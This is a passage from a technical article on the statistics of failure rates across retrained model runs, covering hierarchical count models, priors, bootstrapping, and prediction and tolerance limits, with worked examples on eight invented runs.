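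*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports similar behaviour in very small networks, with about 12,000 parameters, that can suddenly begin to generalise late in training. Near the transition, the seed or even harmless rounding differences could determine whether this happened. The paper recommends reporting success rates over many seeds. An earlier paper, *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), compared five runs that differed only in the order of the training data. One or two of the runs did much worse than the others on three unfamiliar test sets. The agreement across test sets suggests real differences between the runs, but five runs are too few to show whether there are two groups or one group with a long tail.

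In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the fine-tuning study with a 7.7-point spread in accuracy, the spread seems to come from one bad run. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and omitted the required final answer line in 10%, 41% and 3% of responses, respectively. The researchers suggest that roughly one run in three may collapse in this way. But one bad run out of three is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 91%, so the study provides little evidence of how often to expect a collapse. The collapse affected logic and answer format rather than safety. All three runs reasoned in Greek, as intended, so a new seed can disrupt one behaviour without affecting another.

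These studies show that different seeds can split runs of one recipe into separate groups when the recipe is close to the point at which a behaviour appears. None of them shows such a split between aligned and misaligned runs.

### How rare the measured failures were

If rarity itself increased relative variation, the rarest failures in these studies should have the largest relative spread. The table counts every wrong answer as a failure, and its spreads include sampling noise.

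| Runs | What counts as a failure | Mean failure rate | Relative spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues, 100 runs | Wrong on the standard test | 16% | 0.03 at most |
| | Wrong when subject and object swap | 81% | 0.21 |
| D'Amour and colleagues, 50 runs | Wrong on ordinary images | 24% | 0.005 |
| | Wrong on pixelated images | 80% | 0.03 |
| | Wrong on ObjectNet | 74% | 0.003 |
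| Le and Cao, 10 runs | Wrong on the standard test | 0.5% | 0.11 |
| | No proof of robustness, middle setting | 46% | 0.63 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 3 runs | Points lost on the benchmark | 26% | 0.17 |
| | Missing answer line | 18% | 1.1 |

The table doesn't show such a pattern. In the studies by McCoy, D'Amour and Le, the measures with the largest spreads were unusual tests on which failures were more common. These results support the argument that training weakly constrains behaviour on unusual inputs, but they don't test the threshold argument, which concerns failures far out in the tail. The one failure rate below 1% doesn't test it either, because it comes from the digit classifiers that Le and Cao trained to a fixed accuracy.

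Common failures can also vary widely. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish language model with 151 million parameters. Three training seeds with identical data gave 3, 9 and 18 failures in 50 trials each on a test of the model's identity. The average failure rate is 20%. If the trials were independent, the moment estimate of τ/μ is about 0.7, compared with a relative spread of 0.14 for a 20% failure rate in the threshold calculation.

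The closest data on rare failures come from Knight and Leveson, who tested 27 programs written by people rather than trained models. The programs failed about seven times in 10,000 on average, with a relative spread of 2.7. No study here measured a one-in-a-million output across retrained language models, so the expected increase in relative variation at that rate is still an extrapolation.

### When rare failures do not vary more

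A failure can be rare because the inputs that cause it are rare. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a question that every run answers harmfully every time. The failure rate is then one in a million for every run, and τ is zero. The threshold argument applies when a failure is unlikely even on the inputs that can cause it, so that a slight change in the model can make it more or less likely.

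Something similar happens when the training data lead every run to make the same mistake. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, as opposed to a failure due to underspecification. Their example is an image classifier for skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks help predict the diagnosis in the training images, so any model that fits those images well is likely to use them, and a developer can expect retrained models to share the fault.

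A rare failure's rate also varies little between runs, relative to its average, if the failure arises from thousands of prompts whose rates vary independently, since most of the differences will cancel. If the log-odds of rare and common failures shift equally between runs, a failure rate of one in a million will vary only slightly more, in relative terms, than a rate of 5%, however many prompts there are.

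Across the Brazilian maternity centres, the relative spread was about the same for uterine rupture as for postpartum haemorrhage, which is much more common. So a developer who knows τ/μ for a common failure can't assume that τ/μ for a rare one is larger, or that it is similar. The only direct way to find out is to count the rare failure in several runs.

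## Fitting a hierarchical model to failure counts

The eight invented runs failed between 3 and 61 times in 100,000 outputs, and moment estimates give the mean and standard deviation of the recipe's failure rates. To estimate the rate that only one run in a thousand would exceed, an analyst also has to assume a shape for the distribution of rates and fit it to the counts, because populations with the same mean and standard deviation can have very different worst runs.

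### Three shapes for the population of runs

Each of the following models completes the two-level model by specifying how p_j, the failure rate of run j, varies between runs.

The beta-binomial model draws p_j from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The mean rate is a/(a + b), the intra-run correlation is 1/(a + b + 1), and the probability of x failures has an exact formula, in which B is the beta function:

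P(x) = (n choose x) · B(x + a, n − x + b) / B(a, b)

When failures are rare, the share of runs above a given failure rate falls roughly exponentially under the model as that rate rises. The model therefore assumes that runs far worse than the rest almost never happen.

The second model gives the log-odds a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ:

ln(p_j/(1 − p_j)) = m + σz_j, where z_j is a standard normal draw

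Raising the log-odds by σ multiplies a rare failure rate by about e^σ, so very bad runs are more common than in the beta-binomial model. The probability of a count is an integral that software has to evaluate numerically. In *Model Uncertainty in Latent Gaussian Models with Univariate Link Function*, Steel and Zens (2024) present this model as a flexible alternative to the beta-binomial. They justify the normal curve by the central limit theorem, since the sum of many small independent influences on the log-odds would be approximately normal. That argument fails if a single event in training, such as learning a bad habit, causes most of the difference between runs.

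The third model is a mixture of low-rate and high-rate runs, with a share w of high-rate runs:

P(x) = (1 − w) · Bin(x; n, p_low) + w · Bin(x; n, p_high)

In this model, no run can have a failure rate above p_high. Two fixed rates can't describe the eight counts, because the run with 22 failures is too far from both the run with 61 and the other six. Letting rates vary within each group would solve this, but would require five parameters, too many for eight counts. A more basic problem is that if one run in ten is bad, eight runs include no bad run 43% of the time, and the counts then contain no information about p_high.

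### Two fits to the same eight counts

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameter values that make the observed counts most probable. Applied to the eight runs, it gives:

| | Beta-binomial | Normal log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted parameters | a = 1.18, b = 7,830 | m = −9.29, σ = 0.92 |
| Median failure rate | 0.011% | 0.009% |
| Mean failure rate | 0.015% | 0.014% |
| Relative spread, τ/μ | 0.92 | 1.15 |
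| Rate that 95% of runs stay below | 0.042% | 0.042% |
| Rate that 99.9% of runs stay below | 0.094% | 0.16% |

The models agree on the 95% quantile, which lies within the range of the observed rates. At the 99.9% quantile they differ by a factor of 1.7. This difference comes from the assumed shapes of the distributions, because eight runs contain almost no information about the worst run in a thousand. The counts are about three times as probable under the normal log-odds fit, which is only weak evidence in its favour.

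Both relative spreads are below the moment estimate of 1.3 because that estimate squares the deviations, which gives the run with 61 failures more weight than maximum likelihood does. The quantiles don't include the uncertainty in the fitted parameters, so they are not yet limits for a new run.

### Shrinkage

A hierarchical model also improves the estimate for each tested run by combining its count with what the other runs show about the population. In the beta-binomial model, the estimate for run j is

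(x_j + a)/(n + a + b)

This equals the rate the tester would get by adding a + b imaginary outputs, a of them failures, to the real test. It is a weighted average of the run's measured rate and the population mean, and it gives the population mean a weight of (a + b)/(n + a + b). Statisticians call the movement towards the mean shrinkage.

For the run with 61 failures, the mean gets a weight of 7,830/107,830, or 7.3%. The estimate is 0.927 × 61 + 0.073 × 15, or 57.7 failures per 100,000, so shrinkage changes the estimate little after such a long test. If the tester had instead taken only 1,000 outputs from this run and seen one failure, a measured rate of 0.1%, the mean would get a weight of 89% and the estimate would be 0.025%.

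The shrunken estimate is sensible if the run came from the fitted population. But if the recipe sometimes produces a separate group of bad runs, the single failure may be the first sign that this run is one of them, and shrinkage would hide it. In that case, testing the run further is more useful than improving the formula. The shrunken estimates also vary less than the true rates, so their spread underestimates τ.

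### Runs with no failures

The log-odds of a measured rate of zero is minus infinity. A common fix is to add half a failure and half a success to each run's counts, then treat the resulting log-odds as normally distributed measurements. When failures are rare, this can make runs appear to differ only because their sample sizes differ. Suppose two runs have no failures, one in 1,000 outputs and the other in 100,000. The adjusted rates are 0.05% and 0.0005%, and their log-odds differ by 4.6. The usual standard error of that difference is 2.0, so the difference appears statistically significant (p = 0.02).

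The exact binomial likelihood avoids this. A run without failures contributes the factor (1 − p)^n, which is almost 1 when p is well below 1/n and falls towards zero as p rises above it. The short test therefore rules out only high rates, and the long test also rules out lower ones. Steel and Zens list natural handling of zeros as an advantage of models like theirs over regressions on transformed counts.

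*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a study of how reasoning models follow hints, uses both methods in one statistical model. It adds half a count when calculating an explanatory variable, which is how strongly a reasoning model favoured an answer without the hint. It uses a binomial likelihood for the outcome counts.

Giving each run its own unrestricted log-odds doesn't work either, because the best-fitting value for a run without failures is still minus infinity. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports a similar problem with repeated attempts at programming tasks. In 81.9% of the combinations of task and condition, either every attempt succeeded or none did. The researchers concluded that they couldn't estimate a logistic mixed model and used a linear model of the probability instead. A linear model is unsuitable for rare failures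 because it can predict negative rates. Weakly informative priors, which mildly discourage extreme values, are a better solution.

### Why the estimated spread is often zero

Like the moment estimate, maximum likelihood often estimates τ as zero when there are few runs. When failures are rare and every run has the same number of outputs, this normally happens if the variance of the failure counts, calculated by dividing by the number of runs, is no larger than their mean.

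The first three of the eight runs failed 3, 7 and 4 times. Their variance, 2.9, is below their mean, 4.7, so the estimate of τ is zero. A developer who stopped there would conclude that every run of the recipe fails 4.7 times in 100,000 outputs, but the seventh run fails 13 times as often.

Maximum likelihood often estimates τ as zero even when runs differ. In a normal approximation, if the between-run variance equals the sampling variance, this happens 53% of the time with three runs and 22% of the time with eight. If the between-run variance is four times the sampling variance, it still happens 26% of the time with three runs. This error is dangerous because a τ of zero makes the limit for a new run the same as the limit for the average run.

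A Bayesian analysis multiplies a prior distribution for σ by the likelihood to obtain a posterior distribution, which covers every value of σ reasonably compatible with the counts rather than a single best estimate. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automated grading, refitted its largest model this way to avoid overconfidence from variance estimates at the boundary.

### How much the prior matters

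With few runs, the choice of prior can considerably change the estimated variation between runs. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, showed this with data on coaching programmes for a university entrance test at eight schools. A uniform prior on the standard deviation between schools worked well. With an inverse-gamma prior on the variance, a popular alternative meant to add no information, the posterior largely reproduced the prior's peak near zero.

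Gelman then kept only the first three schools. The uniform prior now gave a long tail of unrealistically large standard deviations. A half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and declines slowly, removed most of that tail. He recommends a uniform prior for about five or more groups and a half-t prior, such as the half-Cauchy, for fewer.

Later work mostly supports him. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argue that the half-Cauchy should be the default when an analysis needs a proper prior. In the simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors gave less bias in most settings, though inverse-gamma priors generally gave shorter intervals with similar coverage.

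The same comparison for the invented runs uses the normal log-odds model, a flat prior on the mean log-odds and one of two priors on σ. The first is a half-normal distribution with scale 0.5, which gives values above 1 a probability of about 5%. The second is a half-Cauchy with scale 1, which gives them a probability of 50%. These are approximate results:

| Runs in the fit | Prior for σ | Posterior median of σ | Value with 95% of the posterior below it | Worst run in 20 relative to the median run, at that value |
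|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | Half-normal, 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.8 | 4 times |
| First three | Half-Cauchy, 1 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 14 times |
| All eight | Half-normal, 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 7 times |
| All eight | Half-Cauchy, 1 | 1.02 | 1.7 | 16 times |

Switching from the half-normal to the half-Cauchy prior doubles the upper value of σ with three runs and raises it by about 40% with eight. Neither prior gives the false certainty of a zero estimate, but the half-normal comes close, because its upper value after three runs is 0.8, below the maximum-likelihood estimate of 0.92 from all eight. The half-Cauchy's upper value is high enough to allow for the bad runs that appeared later. A uniform prior doesn't work with three runs because its upper value is between 9 and 10, which would allow one run in 20 to fail more than a million times as often as the median run.

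*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how language models transfer grammatical rules between languages, uses the half-normal prior with scale 0.5 for differences between training runs. The study had 72 runs, so the prior mattered much less than it would with three.

Priors can also determine the result when the data are inconclusive. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) compares two simulated models on three tasks. Model B is truly better, by 2.5 percentage points on one task. Resampling the test items gave an interval for the difference that included zero, while a beta-binomial model gave one that excluded it. But the beta-binomial model's priors carried as much weight as about 4,000 test items per task, and they were centred on an accuracy of 50% for model A and 52.5% for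 model B. If both had been centred on 50%, the estimated difference would have been about 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Gelman treats every weakly informative prior as provisional. If the posterior contradicts something the analyst knows, the analyst should add that knowledge to the prior. For failure rates, the best source of such knowledge is how much the rates of similar failures vary between runs of similar recipes.

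### Adding prompts

When all the runs answer the same prompts several times, the analyst can model each combination of run and prompt:

log-odds of failure for run j on prompt i = β + r_j + q_i + u_ji

The last three terms are random effects, each with mean zero and its own variance. Statisticians call the run and prompt effects crossed because every run is tested on every prompt.

| Term | What it captures | New run, same prompts | New run, new prompts |
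|---|---|---|---|
| β | The recipe's overall level | kept | kept |
| r_j, run effect | Run j fails more or less often on prompts in general | redrawn | redrawn |
| q_i, prompt effect | Prompt i is more or less likely to cause failures in every run | kept | redrawn |
| u_ji, run-by-prompt effect | Run j is unusually weak or strong on prompt i | redrawn | redrawn |

A new run therefore has its own overall tendency to fail and, like the separately pretrained models in the 150-model study, some prompts on which it in particular is more likely to fail.

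The run-by-prompt effect can matter more than the run effect when a few prompts cause most of the failures. Suppose r_j has a standard deviation of 0.5 and u_ji has a standard deviation of 1. The run effect alone gives the failure rate a relative spread of about 0.53. If one prompt causes half of the failures on average, the run-by-prompt effect on that prompt alone adds a component of about 0.66.

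Estimating u_ji requires more than one output for each combination of run and prompt, because u_ji can't be separated from sampling noise with a single yes-or-no result. Steel and Zens make the same point about their model, in which the extra variance is typically unidentifiable from single binary outcomes. When there are repeated outputs, leaving u_ji out is a mistake, because repeated outputs to one prompt are not independent evidence about the run.

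Whether to treat an effect as random depends on the claim. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats questions as random and models as fixed, which suits a comparison of six particular models. A claim about other models trained the same way requires random run effects, because the tested runs are then a sample from a population.

### Mixed-effects models of replicated training

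Models with both fixed and random effects are called mixed-effects models. Researchers have used them on repeated training runs, but mostly for continuous scores.

Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, fine-tuned a text-summarisation model 30 times, once for each combination of five seeds and six settings of two hyperparameters. They split the variance of the scores for individual summaries by source. Across three versions of the score, the text being summarised accounted for 48 to 63% of the variance, one hyperparameter for 8 to 28%, and the seed for 0.2 to 0.7%.

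The seed's share, which looks negligible, covers only effects common to all the texts. If a seed does badly on particular texts, that variation is in the residual, which accounts for 23 to 28% of the variance. The split doesn't show how much of the residual comes from these interactions, which may be the most important part for rare failures.

*DECoVaC* (Boquet, Delisle and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger experiment, with 9,000 training runs of three image-classification methods. The estimated standard deviation of accuracy was 0.6 percentage points for the seed, 4.2 for the hyperparameters and 2.1 for the residual. The paper's model gives each seed number a single effect shared by all three methods. There is no reason to expect a seed that suits one method to suit another, so much of the real variation between seeds probably ended up in the residual.

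*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* comes closer to a suitable model for failure counts. It has 72 runs, with three seeds in each of 24 training conditions, and models the log-odds of yes-or-no answers with a random effect for each run and each test item. The published formula has no run-by-item effect.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, without assuming a shape for the population. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, extended it to training runs. They pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds and proposed the following procedure, the Multi-Bootstrap:

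1. Draw 25 runs at random from the 25, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw the same number of test examples as in the original test, also with replacement.
3. Calculate the average score of the drawn runs on the drawn examples.
4. Repeat this many times. The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty from both seeds and examples.

When each pretraining run has several fine-tuned copies, the procedure averages over the copies. For an intervention on existing models, it draws the same runs with and without the intervention, so differences between pretraining runs largely cancel.

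Sellam and colleagues used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias with altered training text. Training on the altered text from the start gave a bias score 0.064 lower than adding it at the end. Resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005, and resampling only the 60 occupations in the test gave p = 0.053. Resampling both gave p = 0.132, so resampling either one alone would have overstated the evidence.

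In their models, the average bias scores for the 25 pretraining seeds had a standard deviation of 0.11. Variation in later training alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the pretraining seed accounts for roughly four fifths of the variance of those averages.

The Multi-Bootstrap estimates the average over seeds, and its theory assumes many seeds and many examples. It works less well with eight runs when one of them dominates. About a third of resamples from the eight invented runs would leave out the run with 61 failures, and the average failure rate in those resamples would typically be little more than half the average over all eight runs.

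More fundamentally, resampling runs cannot produce a run with a measured rate above the observed maximum of 0.061%, because every resampled run is a copy of an observed one. Yet if the runs are exchangeable, a ninth run has, before any testing, a one in nine chance of having the highest true rate of the nine. If none of the observed runs had failed, every resample would have a failure rate of zero. Resampling the test outputs as well changes the counts slightly but does not create a new run. Estimating rates beyond the worst observed run requires an assumption about the shape of the population, which the analyst then has to check.

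### Checking the fit

The simplest check is to simulate new data from the fitted model. The analyst draws eight failure rates from the fitted distribution, draws a failure count for each, and repeats this thousands of times. If the real data look unusual among the simulated sets, the model is wrong in some way. The largest count is a good feature to compare because the claim is about bad runs.

The beta-binomial fit produces a count of at least 61 in about 11% of simulated sets, and the normal log-odds fit in about 16%. Both models pass, but the check is lenient because the analyst fitted them to that same count.

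Leaving out one run at a time is a harder test. The analyst fits the model to seven runs and calculates the probability of a count at least as high as the eighth run's. Without the worst run, the beta-binomial fit gives a count of 61 or more a probability of about three in ten million, and the normal log-odds fit gives it less than one in ten thousand. Because the run was chosen as the worst of eight, these probabilities should be multiplied by about eight, but both remain very low for a count that the recipe did produce. The beta-binomial does far worse, and this is stronger evidence against it than the comparison of likelihoods.

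A developer should also compare the models at the failure rate that matters for the decision. About one run in 1,600 has a failure rate above 0.1% under the beta-binomial fit, compared with about one in 200 under the normal log-odds fit. A developer who would refuse to release a model that fails more than once in 1,000 outputs should report both fits, because reporting only one would hide this eightfold difference.

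Both fits also give a failure rate above 1% a probability below one in a million, because each uses a single smooth distribution. A recipe with a separate group of very bad runs could easily have produced these eight counts, and these checks could detect that group only if the tested runs included one of its members.

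## Bounding the failure rate of a retrained model and choosing the number of runs

The two models fitted to the eight invented runs gave different estimates of the failure rate of the worst run in a thousand, because each assumed a different shape for the distribution of failure rates. A developer retraining a model can avoid assuming a shape by using the highest failure rate among the old runs as the limit for the new one. This takes many runs. Assuming a shape reduces the number needed, but the limit is then reliable only if the assumed shape is close to the true one.

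### The worst run so far as a limit

Suppose a developer has trained J runs and will train one more by the same recipe. If the runs are exchangeable, each of the J + 1 runs is equally likely to have the highest failure rate. The new run's failure rate therefore exceeds all the earlier ones with probability 1/(J + 1), or less if runs can tie. With 19 earlier runs this probability is 5%, so the highest failure rate among them is a 95% prediction limit, a bound meant to hold for the next run with a stated probability. With eight earlier runs the probability is 11%.

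The 5% applies to the whole procedure, including the training of the first 19 runs. For the invented recipe that produces a bad run one time in ten, the chance of 19 good runs followed by a bad one is 0.9¹⁹ × 0.1, or 1.4%, well below the 5% limit. But a developer who has already seen 19 good runs still has a 10% chance of a bad one next.

The argument works for true failure rates, which the developer can't see, and for measured rates if every run has the same number of test outputs. In the eight-run example, where the worst run failed 61 times in 100,000 outputs, a ninth run has at most a one in nine chance of failing more than 61 times in a test of the same size.

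The ninth run's true rate has at most a 16% chance of exceeding the highest of the eight tested runs' 95% upper limits. For that to happen, either the ninth run's true rate must be higher than all eight tested runs' true rates, or the highest upper limit must be below the highest of those eight true rates. The first has a probability of at most 11%. The second has a probability of at most 5%, because the highest upper limit is at least as high as the limit for the run with the highest true rate, and that run's limit is too low at most 5% of the time. Here the highest upper limit is 0.076%, from the run with 61 failures.

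Developers often retrain more than once. If K further runs follow, the highest of all J + K runs is equally likely to be any of them, so all the new runs stay at or below the old maximum with probability at least

J/(J + K)

If the limit is the highest failure rate among eight old runs, the chance that five new runs all stay within it is only 62%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 19 old runs for every new one, or 95 for five. If the developer can accept one of the five new runs above the limit, 16 old runs are enough, because the limit then fails only when the two highest of the 21 runs are both new. R Documentation's *predIntNparN* manual page shows a similar contrast for intervals with both a lower and an upper limit. At 95%, an interval needs 193 past observations to contain all of the next five, but only 30 to contain at least four.

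A developer could also decide in advance to use the second-worst of the J runs as the limit, which protects against a single abnormal result, such as a count inflated by a labelling fault. The next run exceeds the second-worst with probability 2/(J + 1), so a 95% limit of this kind requires 39 runs.

### A limit for most runs

A prediction limit suits a single planned retraining. Someone who publishes a recipe for others needs a tolerance limit, which is meant to bound the failure rate for at least a stated share of all runs, with stated confidence. Manufacturers had the same need. According to the encyclopedia entry *Wilks, S. S*, Samuel Wilks invented tolerance limits after Walter Shewhart asked for ways to make guarantees about mass-produced lots of parts.

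The worst run can serve as a tolerance limit too. Let c be the failure rate that 95% of runs stay below. The worst of J runs is below c only if all J runs are, which happens with probability 0.95^J. This falls to 5% at 59 runs. So the worst of 59 runs bounds at least 95% of all runs with 95% confidence. For a share P and an error probability α, the required number of runs is

J = ln(α)/ln(P)

rounded up. PNNL's *Nonparametric (Distribution-Free) Tolerance Limits* gives this formula for deciding how many measurements to take in a decontaminated building before people move back in. The calculation is the rule of three with runs in place of outputs, since 3/0.05 is 60.

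| Claim about the worst of the tested runs | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| The next run stays at or below it, with 90% probability | 9 |
| The next run stays at or below it, with 95% probability | 19 |
| The next run stays at or below it, with 99% probability | 99 |
| The next five runs all stay at or below it, with 95% probability | 95 |
| It bounds 90% of all runs, with 90% confidence | 22 |
| It bounds 90% of all runs, with 95% confidence | 29 |
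| It bounds 95% of all runs, with 95% confidence | 59 |
| It bounds 99% of all runs, with 95% confidence | 299 |

The rows with 19 and 59 runs are easy to confuse because both give a 95% figure about future runs. The worst of 19 runs bounds 95% of all runs with only 62% confidence. It still works as a 95% limit for the next run because the times it bounds more than 95% of runs make up for the times it bounds fewer. With eight runs, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that the worst one bounds 69% of all runs.

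### Limits on the log scale

Few developers can afford 59 training runs, or even 19. Fewer are enough if the logarithms of the failure rates are normally distributed. For rare failures, this assumption is practically the same as the normal log-odds model.

Take the logarithm of each run's measured failure rate, and let ȳ be the mean of these logarithms and s their standard deviation. If the population has standard deviation σ on this scale, the difference between the next run's log rate and ȳ has variance σ²(1 + 1/J). The 1 is there because the next run is a fresh draw, and the 1/J because the mean of J runs is itself uncertain. The developer has to use s in place of σ, and Student's t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom allows for the error in s. The 95% limit for the next run is

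exp(ȳ + t · s · √(1 + 1/J))

where t is the value that the t distribution stays below 95% of the time.

The tolerance limit has the form exp(ȳ + k · s). The factor k must be large enough that, in 95% of repetitions of the whole experiment, ȳ + k · s reaches the population's true 95th percentile, which lies 1.645σ above its mean. With few runs, the sample mean and spread can both be low by chance, so k is much larger than 1.645. Its exact value comes from the noncentral t distribution. The table of these factors in GlobalSpec's *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* gives 7.655 for three observations and 4.202 for five.

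The table below uses s = 0.8. If s were exactly right, the true 95% point would be 3.7 times the typical rate. The typical rate is exp(ȳ), the geometric mean of the measured rates.

| Runs (J) | t · √(1 + 1/J) | 95% limit for the next run, relative to the typical rate | k | 95/95 tolerance limit, relative to the typical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.37 | 15 times | 7.66 | 460 times |
| 5 | 2.34 | 6.5 times | 4.20 | 29 times |
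| 10 | 1.92 | 4.7 times | 2.91 | 10 times |
| 20 | 1.77 | 4.1 times | 2.40 | 7 times |

Going from three runs to five more than halves the limit for the next run, while going from ten to twenty lowers it by only about an eighth. The tolerance limit keeps improving for longer as runs are added. With three runs it is useless for most purposes, since a typical rate of one in 10,000 would give a limit of 4.6%. No number of runs brings either limit below 3.7 times the typical rate, because the true failure rate varies between runs.

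Both limits are also very sensitive to s because it appears in an exponent. If three runs happened to give s = 1.6 instead of 0.8, the limit for the next run would be about 220 times the typical rate instead of 15 times. The tolerance limit would be about 200,000 times the typical rate, which is above 100% if the typical rate is one in 10,000.

When a 95% limit for the next run is calculated from five runs, it lies below the true 95th percentile in a little more than a quarter of cases. This is because the next-run factor for five runs, 2.34, is slightly smaller than the tolerance factor of 2.463 that GlobalSpec lists for bounding 95% of the population with 75% confidence from five observations.

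### Applying the limits to the eight runs

For the eight invented runs, the typical rate is 9.1 failures per 100,000 outputs and s is 0.98. The methods give these upper limits:

| What the limit is for | Upper limit | Stated probability or confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight tested models, from pooled counts | 0.017% | 95% |
| The recipe's average failure rate, from the spread between runs | 0.028% | 95%, roughly |
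| Next run, using the worst measured rate | 0.061% | 89% |
| Next run, on the log scale | 0.065% | 95% |
| 95% of all runs, on the log scale | 0.21% | 95% |

The pooled limit treats the 120 failures in 800,000 outputs as if they came from one model. It is correct for the average of these eight models and for a system that sends each request to one of the eight at random. It is far too low as a limit for a new run, since two of the eight runs had measured rates above it.

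The limit for the recipe's average is the mean of 15 per 100,000 plus 1.895 standard errors. The standard error of 6.9 per 100,000 comes from the spread between runs, so the limit allows for the chance that another eight runs would have had a different mean. The limit is rough and probably too low, because there are only eight runs and one of them is far above the rest.

The log-scale limit for the next run is nearly four times the pooled limit because the next run is a single draw from the population. It is also higher than 0.042%, the rate that 95% of runs stay below under both fitted models. That rate was calculated as if the fitted parameters were exact, while the t distribution accounts for the uncertainty in estimating them from eight runs.

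The tolerance limit is about three times higher still, because eight runs can easily vary less than the population they come from, and a tolerance limit has to hold in nearly all of those cases. The limit for the next run may be too low after an unlucky set of eight, as long as it is right 95% of the time overall.

Suppose the developer had trained only the seven runs other than the worst and calculated limits from them. The limit for the next run would have been 0.027%, less than half the worst run's measured rate of 0.061%. The 95/95 tolerance limit would have been 0.064%, just above that rate. Because the omitted run was chosen as the worst of eight, this result doesn't show that the 95% is wrong, but it does show how far above the limit a run can be.

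A developer who plans several retrainings needs a higher limit than one who plans a single retraining. ITRC's *Appendix A Upper Limits Used to Estimate Background Threshold Values*, guidance for deciding whether measurements at a polluted site exceed natural levels, defines its 95% prediction limit for a single future value. To cover five retrainings with 95% probability, a developer can allow each a 1% chance of exceeding the limit. For the eight runs, this gives a limit of 0.21%, almost the same as the tolerance limit.

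The limits on the log scale apply to the next run's measured rate in a test of the same size, because s includes sampling noise. The log of a count x has a sampling variance of about 1/x, which averages 0.15 over the eight runs. Subtracting this from s² = 0.96 leaves 0.81 for the real differences between runs, so the limits are slightly too high for the next run's true rate. A more serious problem is that the formulas don't work if any run has no failures.

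### Coverage with few groups

A limit's coverage is the share of repetitions in which it holds. Statisticians measure it by simulating many data sets from a known population, calculating a limit from each, and checking whether it holds for a new draw. Meta-analyses in medicine usually include only a few studies, and *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies* (Seide, Röver and Friede, 2019) describes the standard random-effects methods as performing poorly in that situation.

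Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, tested Higgins and colleagues' 95% prediction interval, the usual one for a new study's true effect. They simulated 10,000 meta-analyses for each setting. The table gives the percentage of intervals that contained the new study's true effect when all the studies were about the same size.

| Between-study variance divided by sampling variance | 3 studies | 5 studies | 7 studies | 10 studies | 100 studies |
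|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| 1 | 100 | 92.8 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 94.9 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 95.0 | 89.6 | 87.2 | 94.5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 93.9 | 91.5 |

The interval works well with five or more studies if the real differences between studies are large compared with sampling noise. When the differences and the noise are similar in size, coverage gets worse as the number of studies rises from three to ten. With three studies, the formula multiplies the standard error by 12.7, so the interval is wide enough to contain almost any value. The multiplier shrinks quickly as studies are added, while the estimate of the between-study variance is still poor and often zero.

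Unequal study sizes can lower coverage further. At a variance ratio of 1, making one of five studies ten times as large as the others reduced it from 92.8% to 87.2%. Corrections designed for small numbers of studies didn't reliably help. In an example with seven blood pressure trials, one correction widened the interval from (−0.89, 0.98) to (−40.8, 40.9).

For training runs, this favours testing every run on the same, sufficiently large number of outputs. In the eight-run example, the ratio of the table's first two rows on the log scale is 0.81 to 0.15, or about 5. The log-scale formula for the next run can't fail in the same way, because it uses the full spread s without subtracting the sampling noise. But it requires the logs of the measured rates to be close to normally distributed, which they aren't when runs have only a few failures.

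A related problem affects estimates for runs already tested. In *Study specific prediction intervals for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, van Aert, Schmid and colleagues (2021) found that intervals around shrunken estimates of individual studies' effects contain the true effect far less often than they should when the between-study variance is small but not negligible.

A method can have the right coverage on average while its individual intervals cover too much or too little. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* calculated the share of all true effects that lay inside each simulated interval. One method, a parametric bootstrap, averaged close to 95% even with three to five studies. But with five studies and fairly large differences between them, 60% of its intervals contained more than 99% of the true effects, and a few contained only 20 to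 60%. Individual intervals were reliably close to 95% only with a very large number of studies, such as 100. A developer who calculates one limit from five runs therefore can't tell whether it covers nearly all runs or far too few. A tolerance limit addresses this by controlling how often the limit covers too few runs.

Meta-analyses usually combine estimates that are roughly normally distributed, whereas failure counts are whole numbers and often small. Toxicologists have the same kind of count data in their records of untreated control groups from past experiments, which they use to check whether the next control group is consistent with earlier ones. Menssen and Rathjens (2024), in *Prediction intervals for overdispersed binomial endpoints and their application*, simulated such records for a test in which laboratories count damaged cells among 18,000 per group. In the settings with a damage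 rate of 0.1%, each group has 18 damaged cells on average, and the variance of the count ranges from roughly the binomial value to 500 times that. The eight-run example has a similar average, 15 failures per run, and its variance of 25 times the binomial value is within the simulated range.

They first tested three rules that laboratories use in practice:

- Limits from the binomial formula, which ignore differences between groups, contained the next count less than 20% of the time when those differences were large.
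- The mean plus or minus two standard deviations did better, but its upper limit was too low when the counts were skewed. For the eight runs this rule gives an upper limit of 54 failures, below the 61 that one run has already had.
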